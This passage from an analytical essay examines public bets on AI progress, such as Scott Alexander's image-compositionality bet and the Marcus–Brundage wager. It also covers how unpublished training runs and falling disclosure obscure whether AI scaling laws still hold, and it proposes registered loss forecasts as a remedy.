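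François Chollet's closest equivalent to a stated refutation criterion is his series of ARC-AGI puzzles. He claimed that pretraining alone would not solve them, and a model could have proved him wrong at any time between 2020 and 2024. But he has since replaced the puzzles with harder ones twice, and he has not named a score on any version that would make him accept scaling.

Other prominent figures have made claims that are harder to test. Dario Amodei says powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026" but gives no latest date, and Sam Altman gives no unit for intelligence in his formula for it. Ilya Sutskever doesn't name a task that scaled-up models must fail, and Yann LeCun doesn't say how much a developer can change before the result stops being "just" scaling.

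### The bet on image compositionality

The bet with the fullest public record was between Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor. In 2022 Alexander asked DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, for a stained-glass window showing a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. One result showed a creature that was half human and half raven. The model was bad at *compositionality*, which means combining parts as a description specifies. Alexander guessed that a few months of research would fix such faults. Vitor replied that fixing them seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI, and offered to bet.

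In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander expected a successor "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" to solve the problems. He was predicting an effect of scale, but the terms of the bet did not mention it. On 1 June 2025 he would choose the best image generator that either man could access and have it draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. He would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The loser would pay $100, and Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

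Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Google's Imagen had satisfied three prompts, while DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had satisfied none. Parti, another Google model, satisfied two and produced a correct picture for a third on its eleventh try, one try too late. Because Imagen refused to draw people, he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He took the result as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough. But Google had announced Imagen before he made the bet, so the three months mainly reflect how long it took him to get access.

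Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, checked the claim. Its staff first tried to guess the prompts from the pictures. Nobody guessed that the fox was wearing lipstick, that the robot was a farmer or that the llama's bell was on its tail. Ten raters then judged the pictures against the actual prompts. Only the cat clearly passed, and the raters split five to five on the best llama. Surge AI concluded that the bet should continue, and Alexander accepted this. Surge AI gave his possible winnings as $3,000, but he quotes the agreed terms as $100.

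Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked forecasters whether a model would win the bet during 2023, as judged by Surge's chief, Edwin Chen. The page shows 85 forecasters and a community prediction of 90 per cent, but the question resolved No. Chen's team tested DALL-E 3 in January 2024, and the model passed two prompts, one fewer than it needed to win. Alexander later recalled a figure of 62 per cent on prediction markets, which may refer to another site. The forecasters had to predict both the models' progress and Chen's strictness, and the angry comments that Alexander reports suggest that many had misjudged the strictness.

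Alexander told the rest of the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The table combines the verdicts.

| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 (Alexander) | Same pictures (Surge's raters) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Chen) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Branwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
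| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child on a llama with a bell on its tail, in a desert | Yes | Split | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

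GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Branwen agreed that Alexander had "clearly won", and accepted an orange-looking basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Branwen is a well-known advocate of scaling, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but Marcus also agreed that Alexander had won on the bet's terms.

Those terms were easier to meet than they sound. If a model draws one picture in ten correctly and its attempts are independent, it has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries at a prompt. It therefore has a 77 per cent chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts and winning the bet. GPT-4o succeeded on all five prompts at the first try, which is much stronger evidence of ability than the terms required.

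### Whether five known prompts show mastery

Alexander's account opens by saying the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus objected that five correct pictures cannot establish mastery. The prompts had been public for three years, so they might have entered the training data, and a company can fix any particular failure by generating extra training examples. He accused Alexander of a motte-and-bailey argument, with success on the prompts as the modest claim and mastery as the bold one. The charge fits Alexander's opening sentence, but Alexander also reported that GPT-4o failed a harder prompt about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven.

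Marcus then tried prompts of his own. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He inferred that the model did better on published prompts than on new ones. But his prompt was also harder, with more characters and unusual numbers of limbs and heads. GPT-4o did correctly draw another new prompt, a scientist in a nightclub with a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee, which is close in difficulty to those in the bet. To separate contamination from difficulty, someone would have to write similar prompts, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. The difference between a later model's scores on the two halves would show how much publication had helped.

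Alexander had taken a small precaution of this kind in 2022, when he gave Marcus's old text prompts to a newer GPT-3. He also tried a conceptually similar version of each prompt and found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* records the same dispute over the next model. One participant thought that examples written specially for training would help a model, but doubted that scraping blog posts about its failures would.

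The bet therefore tested general progress in image generation, along with the wording of "correct in every particular", but gave little information about scale. DALL-E 2 was a dedicated image generator and GPT-4o is a chat model that also draws, so they differ in design and training as well as in size. The result still counts against Vitor's original claim, because GPT-4o should have failed if drawing the five scenes required general AI.

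### Marcus's offers and the bet on 2027

While arguing with Alexander in 2022, Marcus offered him a different bet. He predicted that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and it was "basically the same architecture but with more data", they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

Alexander declined the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many failures. Unlike the other bets, it tried to hold the architecture fixed, but only OpenAI knew whether GPT-4 met that condition. Counting failures without counting attempts is also a weak measure. A tester who asks 150 questions will find about three failures in a model that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and about 30 in one that is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Either result could satisfy a critic looking for examples,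 although the second model fails ten times as often.

Alexander published his own probabilities instead. He gave a 97 per cent chance that a language model Marcus would admit was significantly better would appear before 2030. He gave only a 40 per cent chance that the first general AI would involve no further paradigm shift, apart from additions such as sensors and longer inputs. So although he is one of scaling's best-known defenders, he thought the purest general-AI version of the hypothesis was more likely false than true.

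In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* (2024), Marcus also offered to bet Musk up to $10 million against his forecast of an AI smarter than any single person around the end of 2025. An investor, Damion Hankejh, had proposed raising the stake to that level. Musk doesn't appear to have accepted. The best systems scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast. Like the 2022 offer, the bet would have tested whether AI met a definition by a certain date, not what a given amount of compute could produce.

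Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Gary Marcus. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024), they set out ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn a new video game within minutes or hours |
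| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check |

If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91 per cent confident for the bet to be worth making. Marcus asked readers not to infer his own confidence from the odds. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance. On the same page, the forecast was 96 per cent that more than two of Marcus's proposed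 achievements would happen before 2030, so the forecasters expected progress in general but apparently doubted that it would cover eight such tasks by 2027.

Even if AI systems manage all six of the easier tasks, Brundage still needs two of the four hardest. Three of those depend on whether a jury would think the work worthy of a prize. The fourth, on proofs, is easier to judge, but an amendment requires success on all 20 papers in the test. A system with a 95 per cent chance of handling each paper correctly would have only about a 36 per cent chance of passing.

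The bet is still open as of October 2026, and the judges, whom both men must approve, may take months after the deadline to decide. Some of the ordinary tasks are close to what forecasters now expect AI to do. For example, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives about an 80 per cent chance that during the year an AI will play a video game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. Its author relied heavily on two AI models to score the forecasts in August, which is a risky way to judge AI progress.

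Marcus and Brundage wanted to know what is feasible at a modest cost, about a million dollars of compute and ten person-weeks of work per task. This limit covers using a system but not training it, and the system may use any method. If a program that combined a language model with symbolic reasoning did eight of the tasks, Marcus would lose the bet but still be right about what AI needed. The bet therefore tests general AI progress by a set date.

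### Barnett's bets

*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, contains one of the few bets that mention compute. They were responding in April 2022 to a post claiming more than a 30 per cent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by the start of 2026, and also offered a version running to 2030 at odds of 3 to 1 in their favour.

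Four milestones were scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and olympiad problems. Two others were a robot that could handle a household's dishes and Tesla cars that made fewer than one major mistake in 100,000 miles. The seventh was a training run that used more than 10^30 FLOP, or hardware worth a billion dollars at cloud prices.

The compute milestone combined two thresholds that are very far apart, a billion dollars and 10^30 FLOP. DeepMind paid about a million dollars for AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, and at that price a billion dollars would buy 10^26 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the second threshold. The milestone also measured only what laboratories would spend, not what the money would achieve.

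Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, nearly three years early, because he thought he could win only on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett had come to think the terms were poor even for someone who expected slow progress. Guessing scores 25 per cent on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, so 80 per cent on every subject would not show high competence, and scores were already on course to pass that level. According to a later commenter, AI systems had since met the test and mathematics milestones but not the two in the physical world.

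Other readers said the bet did not contradict the post it responded to. Someone could agree with the post, giving dangerous AI a 30 per cent chance and good exam scores a much higher one, and still accept or refuse the bet. Barnett replied that good concrete bets on AI timelines are very hard to devise. He also said he sees a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy, so losing the bet did not prove that general AI was near. He and Besiroglu had bet on general progress, and lost mainly because of the terms they chose.

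In January 2023 Barnett took the optimistic side of a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Caplan's midterm in labour economics, and Caplan (2023) argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95 per cent of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. By 30 January 2029 Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, which gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A on at least five. Caplan grades the papers, and the economist Alex Tabarrok hears appeals.

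Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, where 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He first suspected that his blog post had entered the training data, but friends assured him there was no new training data. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a better check, in which GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the top mark, on his new midterm for autumn 2023. Barnett had also graded the earlier exam and given it an A in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, but was not yet sure that the model would win.

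Caplan did not concede. He gave himself a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning through luck. That is about right for an AI with a 90 per cent chance of an A on each exam, which would miss the target of five out of six about 11 per cent of the time. The bet formally stays open until 2029. It tests AI progress on one professor's exams, whether or not it comes from scaling. Using the most recent papers protects well against memorised answers, but Caplan has a stake in the result and marks written explanations himself, so the appeal to Tabarrok matters.

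### Conditions for a fair test

No bet described here held the method fixed while compute grew, so none tested the scaling hypothesis itself. The table compares the bets on the conditions such a test would need.

| Bet or offer | Fixed architecture | Named compute | Hidden items | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and Vitor | No | No | No, public for three years | Partly: Branwen, agreed in advance but an advocate of scaling |
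| Marcus and Davis's GPT-4 offer | Attempted, but outsiders couldn't check it | No | Yes, new questions | None named |
| Marcus and Brundage | No | Only a cost cap for each task | Partly, through unseen films, novels and games | Yes, a panel that both approve |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | No | As one milestone among seven | No, public benchmarks, though they excluded contaminated results | No judge named; written rules |
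| Barnett and Caplan | No | No | Yes, exams not yet written | No, though Tabarrok can overrule the grader |

To meet the first two conditions, a laboratory would use one recipe to train models of several sizes, for example from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and publish a predicted score for a 10^27 FLOP model before training it. It would report pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute separately, so that it could not make up a shortfall in one by using more of another. If the laboratory changed the recipe for the large run, it would also have to train small models with the new recipe.

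An outside group would write several hundred test questions after the developers had fixed the training data, and keep them secret until the run was over. On five questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so chance alone could produce almost any result. On 400 questions the standard error is 2.5 points, so a score of 50 would clearly miss a forecast of 60. The judges should not know which model produced which answer, and before seeing any answers they should agree on how to score borderline cases, such as how red a basketball must be. Everyone should also agree on the number of attempts in advance and score the share that succeed.

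A bet also needs careful wording, since one loose term can decide it. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling gives the example of a proposed bet on jobs that the proposer would lose if any "occupational category" shed half its workers by February 2029. The proposer could lose because one tiny category fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000, even if the rest of the labour market hardly changed.

The two sides also have to expect different results. Alexander and Marcus agreed that GPT-4 would make mistakes, so no outcome of that offer could have changed either man's mind. Aaronson noticed that their probabilities for 2030 differed much less than their rhetoric did. A useful test would use a task on which one side gives, say, an 80 per cent chance of success at a stated scale and the other gives 20, so that either result would be evidence against one of them.

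## What unpublished training runs hide

A laboratory could run the controlled test that the public bets lacked and keep the result to itself. Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs. If a run disappoints, the company can release the model under a more modest name, use it to train smaller models, delay it or drop it. People who judge the scaling hypothesis by released models are therefore judging a sample that the companies chose.

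### How selection straightens a curve

Suppose three companies each train one model at each of four scales, and a test gives every model a score out of 100. Customers expect ten more points for each tenfold increase in compute. A company therefore releases a model only if it scores no more than one point below that trend.

| Compute, relative to the smallest models | Scores of the three models | Average of all three | Average of those released |
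|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29, 30, 31 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 39, 40, 41 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 42, 46, 50 | 46 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 42, 48, 60 | 50 | 60 |

The average score of all the models rises by 10 points, then 6, then 4, so the curve is flattening. Outsiders see only the published scores of 30, 40, 50 and 60, which rise in a straight line. Those scores are all accurate, but the model that scored 60 may have had better data or luckier settings, and outsiders would credit its compute.

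Selection can happen without intent to deceive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who says that companies run experiments to make sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a long and costly pretraining run. A recipe that stops improving with size in those experiments never gets a large run, so the large models people see come from recipes chosen because they scaled well. These models support the claim that some recipe keeps improving with compute, which is weaker than the claim that compute reliably helps.

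Most of this work is unpublished. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used less than half of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

Companies sometimes publish disappointing results. DeepMind published Gopher's poor loss before Hoffmann and colleagues had explained it. If DeepMind had published only Chinchilla, the loss curve would have looked smoother and nobody outside the company would have known there was a problem to explain.

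### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* reported that the models underlying products such as ChatGPT were improving more slowly, and that OpenAI was developing new techniques to compensate. Google was also making changes after similar difficulties. Bloomberg soon reported difficulties at Anthropic too, in an article that NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. The table separates what unnamed people told Bloomberg from what the companies said, as reported in that article.

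| Model | What unnamed people said | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Orion | It missed the company's performance target, did badly on coding questions it had not trained on, and was a smaller step than GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. | OpenAI declined to comment. |
| Google's next Gemini | It fell short of internal expectations. | Google DeepMind was "pleased with the progress we're seeing". |
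| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | It beat the older Opus, but by less than it should have for its size and cost. | Anthropic still planned to release it but gave no date. It said that removing the model from its website was a marketing decision. |

None of these accounts includes a loss or a compute figure. They describe performance relative to targets that only the companies knew, so they are evidence that returns fell short of the companies' hopes, but almost no evidence on whether the loss curve departed from its earlier trend.

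Scaling also partly predicts a smaller gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* repeats The Information's finding that Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. By the estimate quoted earlier, GPT-4 used about 65 times GPT-3's compute, an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude. If Orion used ten times GPT-4's compute, which is a guess, the increase was only one order of magnitude. With equal gains per order of magnitude, Orion's gain would have been a little over half as large as GPT-4's.

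Anonymous staff also said that Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter's account of the reports. On the same guess, Orion had by then used 2.5 times GPT-4's compute, and its total compute would still grow fourfold. On Branwen's curve, that increase would cut the loss by a further 6 per cent, so a modest final gain is compatible with an intact power law.

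The unnamed people deserve some trust, since one correctly told Bloomberg that OpenAI was unlikely to release Orion before early 2025. But disappointed people have more reason to call a reporter than people whose run went as planned, so leaks are a selected sample too.

Ilya Sutskever told Reuters on the record that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, according to Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. He had left OpenAI earlier that year to found a competitor, so he had an interest in the search for other methods and may not have seen OpenAI's latest results. Dario Amodei, whose company was one of the three, called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on their continuing but was not certain.

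A bend in the scaling law could explain why three companies had trouble at once, but so could a shortage of good text, because all three had drawn on much the same public web.

### Orion's release as GPT-4.5

Sam Altman announced in February 2025 that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5. The name suggested a smaller advance than "GPT-5", the name that Bloomberg had noted many people in the industry would expect for the next big model after GPT-4. In the model's system card, a document on its safety tests, OpenAI (2025) called GPT-4.5 its largest language model but also wrote that it "is not a frontier model". GPT-4.5 scored below o1 and o3-mini, two smaller reasoning models, on most of the card's tests for dangerous capabilities. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* points out that the updated card released at launch left out the sentence about the frontier.

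The card also describes GPT-4.5 as improving on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than ten times. This could mean that OpenAI used ten times as much compute, or that effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, was ten times as high. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the launch post, attributes the model to more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations", and gives no FLOP figure. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, the company also withheld the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods.

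The launch post does include test scores, in per cent.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer (coding) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, with a large advantage in factual knowledge, but reasoning training did far more for mathematics and software repair. The title of The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Axios, by contrast, wrote in *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) that pretraining had begun to offer diminishing returns.

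We can't tell from the scores which is right, because GPT-4o isn't a smaller model trained by GPT-4.5's method, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the difference in compute. A loss forecast like the one OpenAI made for GPT-4 would have helped, but GPT-4.5's launch post has neither a forecast nor a loss curve.

Other companies' models complicate the comparison further. The Decoder noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it described as significantly smaller, beat GPT-4.5 in many areas. It suggested that this was partly because GPT-4.5 had older training data, with a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, and methods for generating data had advanced since then.

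OpenAI acknowledged that cost was a problem with GPT-4.5. It called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and said it wasn't sure whether to keep offering it to outside developers in the long term. Only unnamed people have said how far the model fell short of OpenAI's hopes.

### Meta's Behemoth

Llama 4 Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token, and Meta described it as "one of the smartest LLMs", according to *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025). In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the model's release. People quoted in *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (Dow Jones, 2025) said that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly and that staff wondered whether its gains over earlier versions justified releasing it.

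Meta had internally planned to release Behemoth in April, then June, and then "fall or later". Nusca (2025) pointed out in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that the company had never publicly committed to a date, so without the leak, outsiders would have had no missed deadline to notice. Many outlets carried the story, but they relied on the same Journal report, so their agreement adds no evidence.

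Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* reports that training challenges had hurt the model's performance. If so, Behemoth may be evidence about Meta's engineering more than about scaling.

Behemoth was also used to train other models, so an unreleased model is not necessarily a failed one. Leaving such models out of a comparison creates a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose a company spends 10^26 FLOP on a large model and uses its answers to train a small one with 10^25 FLOP. If the company releases only the small model, a chart of released models will show a good score at 10^25 FLOP, and readers will underestimate how much large runs matter.

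The four explanations for these disappointments would look different in a company's own records.

| Explanation | Who proposed it | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Too little suitable data | Two unnamed people, for Orion's coding results | Loss close to the forecast on ordinary text, with poor results mainly in subjects where data was scarce |
| Engineering faults | Capital Brief, for Behemoth | Loss above the forecast, returning to it after a repair |
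| Cost | OpenAI, for the limited future of GPT-4.5; one unnamed person, for Claude 3.5 Opus | Loss and scores close to the forecast, but a model too expensive to offer widely |
| Flattening returns | Sutskever, for pretraining in general | Loss or scores that miss the forecast by more at each larger scale, even with good data and no faults |

### What companies have disclosed since

Disclosure has become rarer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 items of public information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring, because the team made several items harder to satisfy (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*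 (2026) repeats this caution and still treated the 2025 edition as current in October 2026.

The index has one item for the compute used in the final training run and another for the total including experiments. Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed either figure. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine compute items. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that the models thought to have used the most compute came from the developers who disclosed least about it.

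Neither the developers nor Epoch AI appear to have published a training-compute figure for any closed frontier model of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the company's September model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", a description that doesn't reveal how large the pretraining run was or which bet improved the model.

Grok 4's training run is still the largest with a known compute estimate. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, someone would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone did, or what loss such a model reached.

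Third-party estimates only partly fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute each of five leading developers uses for research, training and inference. These are company-wide totals, so they can't show how much any single run used. Epoch AI's counts of large models include only announced models whose compute it can estimate, so they exclude abandoned runs.

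Some of the estimates are also useless for testing scaling. Epoch AI lists Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a low-precision estimate that it says it inferred from the model's benchmark scores. Suppose a fitted curve associates a score of 60 with 10^25 FLOP. An analyst who uses the curve to estimate the compute of a model that scores 60 will assign it 10^25 FLOP, so the model will lie exactly on the curve even if the developer used ten times as much compute and got a disappointing result. Anyone who correlates scores with compute has to leave such models out.

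### Spending as indirect evidence

An advocate can reply that the companies have seen their own loss curves and keep spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is some evidence that scaling still works, because executives who knew it had stopped working would have a strong reason to cut back.

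Investment is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies also invest in response to revenue, competition and belief. A company whose pretraining curve had flattened might still buy chips to serve its customers or to train reasoning models. According to the same Epoch brief, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which would justify more chips even if nobody trained a larger model. Many buyers are also cloud companies that rent out computers and may never see a lab's loss curves.

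Suppose a company would raise its spending 90 per cent of the time if its scaling curves were holding and 70 per cent of the time if they were bending. Someone who starts at even odds and sees spending rise should be only about 56 per cent confident that the curves are holding.

A decision to pretrain a larger model after seeing the results of the last one would be much better evidence. The record of such decisions is mixed. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI says the total including experiments was probably higher, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also expected the next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since appeared, but nobody outside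 OpenAI can check that forecast without a compute figure.

Labs have released at least one very large model with disappointing results. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked other labs' algorithmic improvements. xAI released the model without its loss curve, so the same four explanations remain open.

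### What open models and replications can show

*Open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, remove some of the secrecy. Outsiders can count the parameters, run any test they like and measure the loss on text written after the model's release, which can't have been in its training data. If a developer releases several sizes trained in the same way, outsiders can plot loss against size. They can also estimate pretraining compute if the developer states how much text it used. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 300 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

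These models are good enough to be relevant, since Epoch's brief puts them about four months behind the best closed models. But their weights don't show how they were developed or how many earlier attempts failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. If a developer trained a model on a larger model's answers, the estimate of its training compute also leaves out the compute spent on the larger model.

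Mozilla also describes a more complete release, a Swiss national model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and published with its weights, data and training code. Researchers could use such a release to test for a bend by repeating the training at several sizes, but only up to the scale that public computers can reach.

Academic replications have the same limit. Researchers can report every run and change one condition at a time to separate a shortage of data from a poor setting. But Grok 4 used about 7,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the published tests of loss forecasts. A replication that finds a straight line shows that the law holds at its own scale and that the method is sound, but it can't rule out a bend that begins at 10^26 FLOP.

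### Disclosures that would settle the question

The most useful disclosure would be a plot of loss against compute for every pretraining run above a fixed size, including abandoned runs. The threshold could be 10^25 FLOP, which European regulation already uses. The company would measure each model on the same held-out text and report its data, its recipe and, if the run was abandoned, the reason. In the invented example, adding the four hidden models would change the public curve from 30, 40, 50 and 60 to 30, 40, 46 and 50.

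Companies have reasons to withhold this information. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers treat compute as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data. A company could keep its absolute compute figures private by reporting compute as a multiple of a reference run, much as OpenAI did when it published its GPT-4 forecast. Competitors would still learn how well the company's recipe scales, but waiting a year or two to publish would make that less harmful, since recipes change quickly.

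With registered predictions, companies would reveal even less before a run. A company would file a forecast with an outside body, giving the expected loss, a margin of error, the planned compute and predicted scores on a few tasks, then publish it beside the result when training ended. One such comparison, for a run on similar text with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, could distinguish the loss of 1.24 predicted by the plain power law from the 1.38 implied by the illustrative floor, if the margin of error were well under 0.14.

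The company would have to register every large run. If each forecast had a 30 per cent chance of coming true by luck, a company that registered five and published only the successes would have at least one success to show 83 per cent of the time. Medical researchers face the same temptation, so they register clinical trials before enrolling patients, which lets others notice when a trial's results never appear. An auditor would have to compare the company's register with the records of its whole computing cluster, because an unregistered run would otherwise look like one of the experiments that already take up most of the compute.
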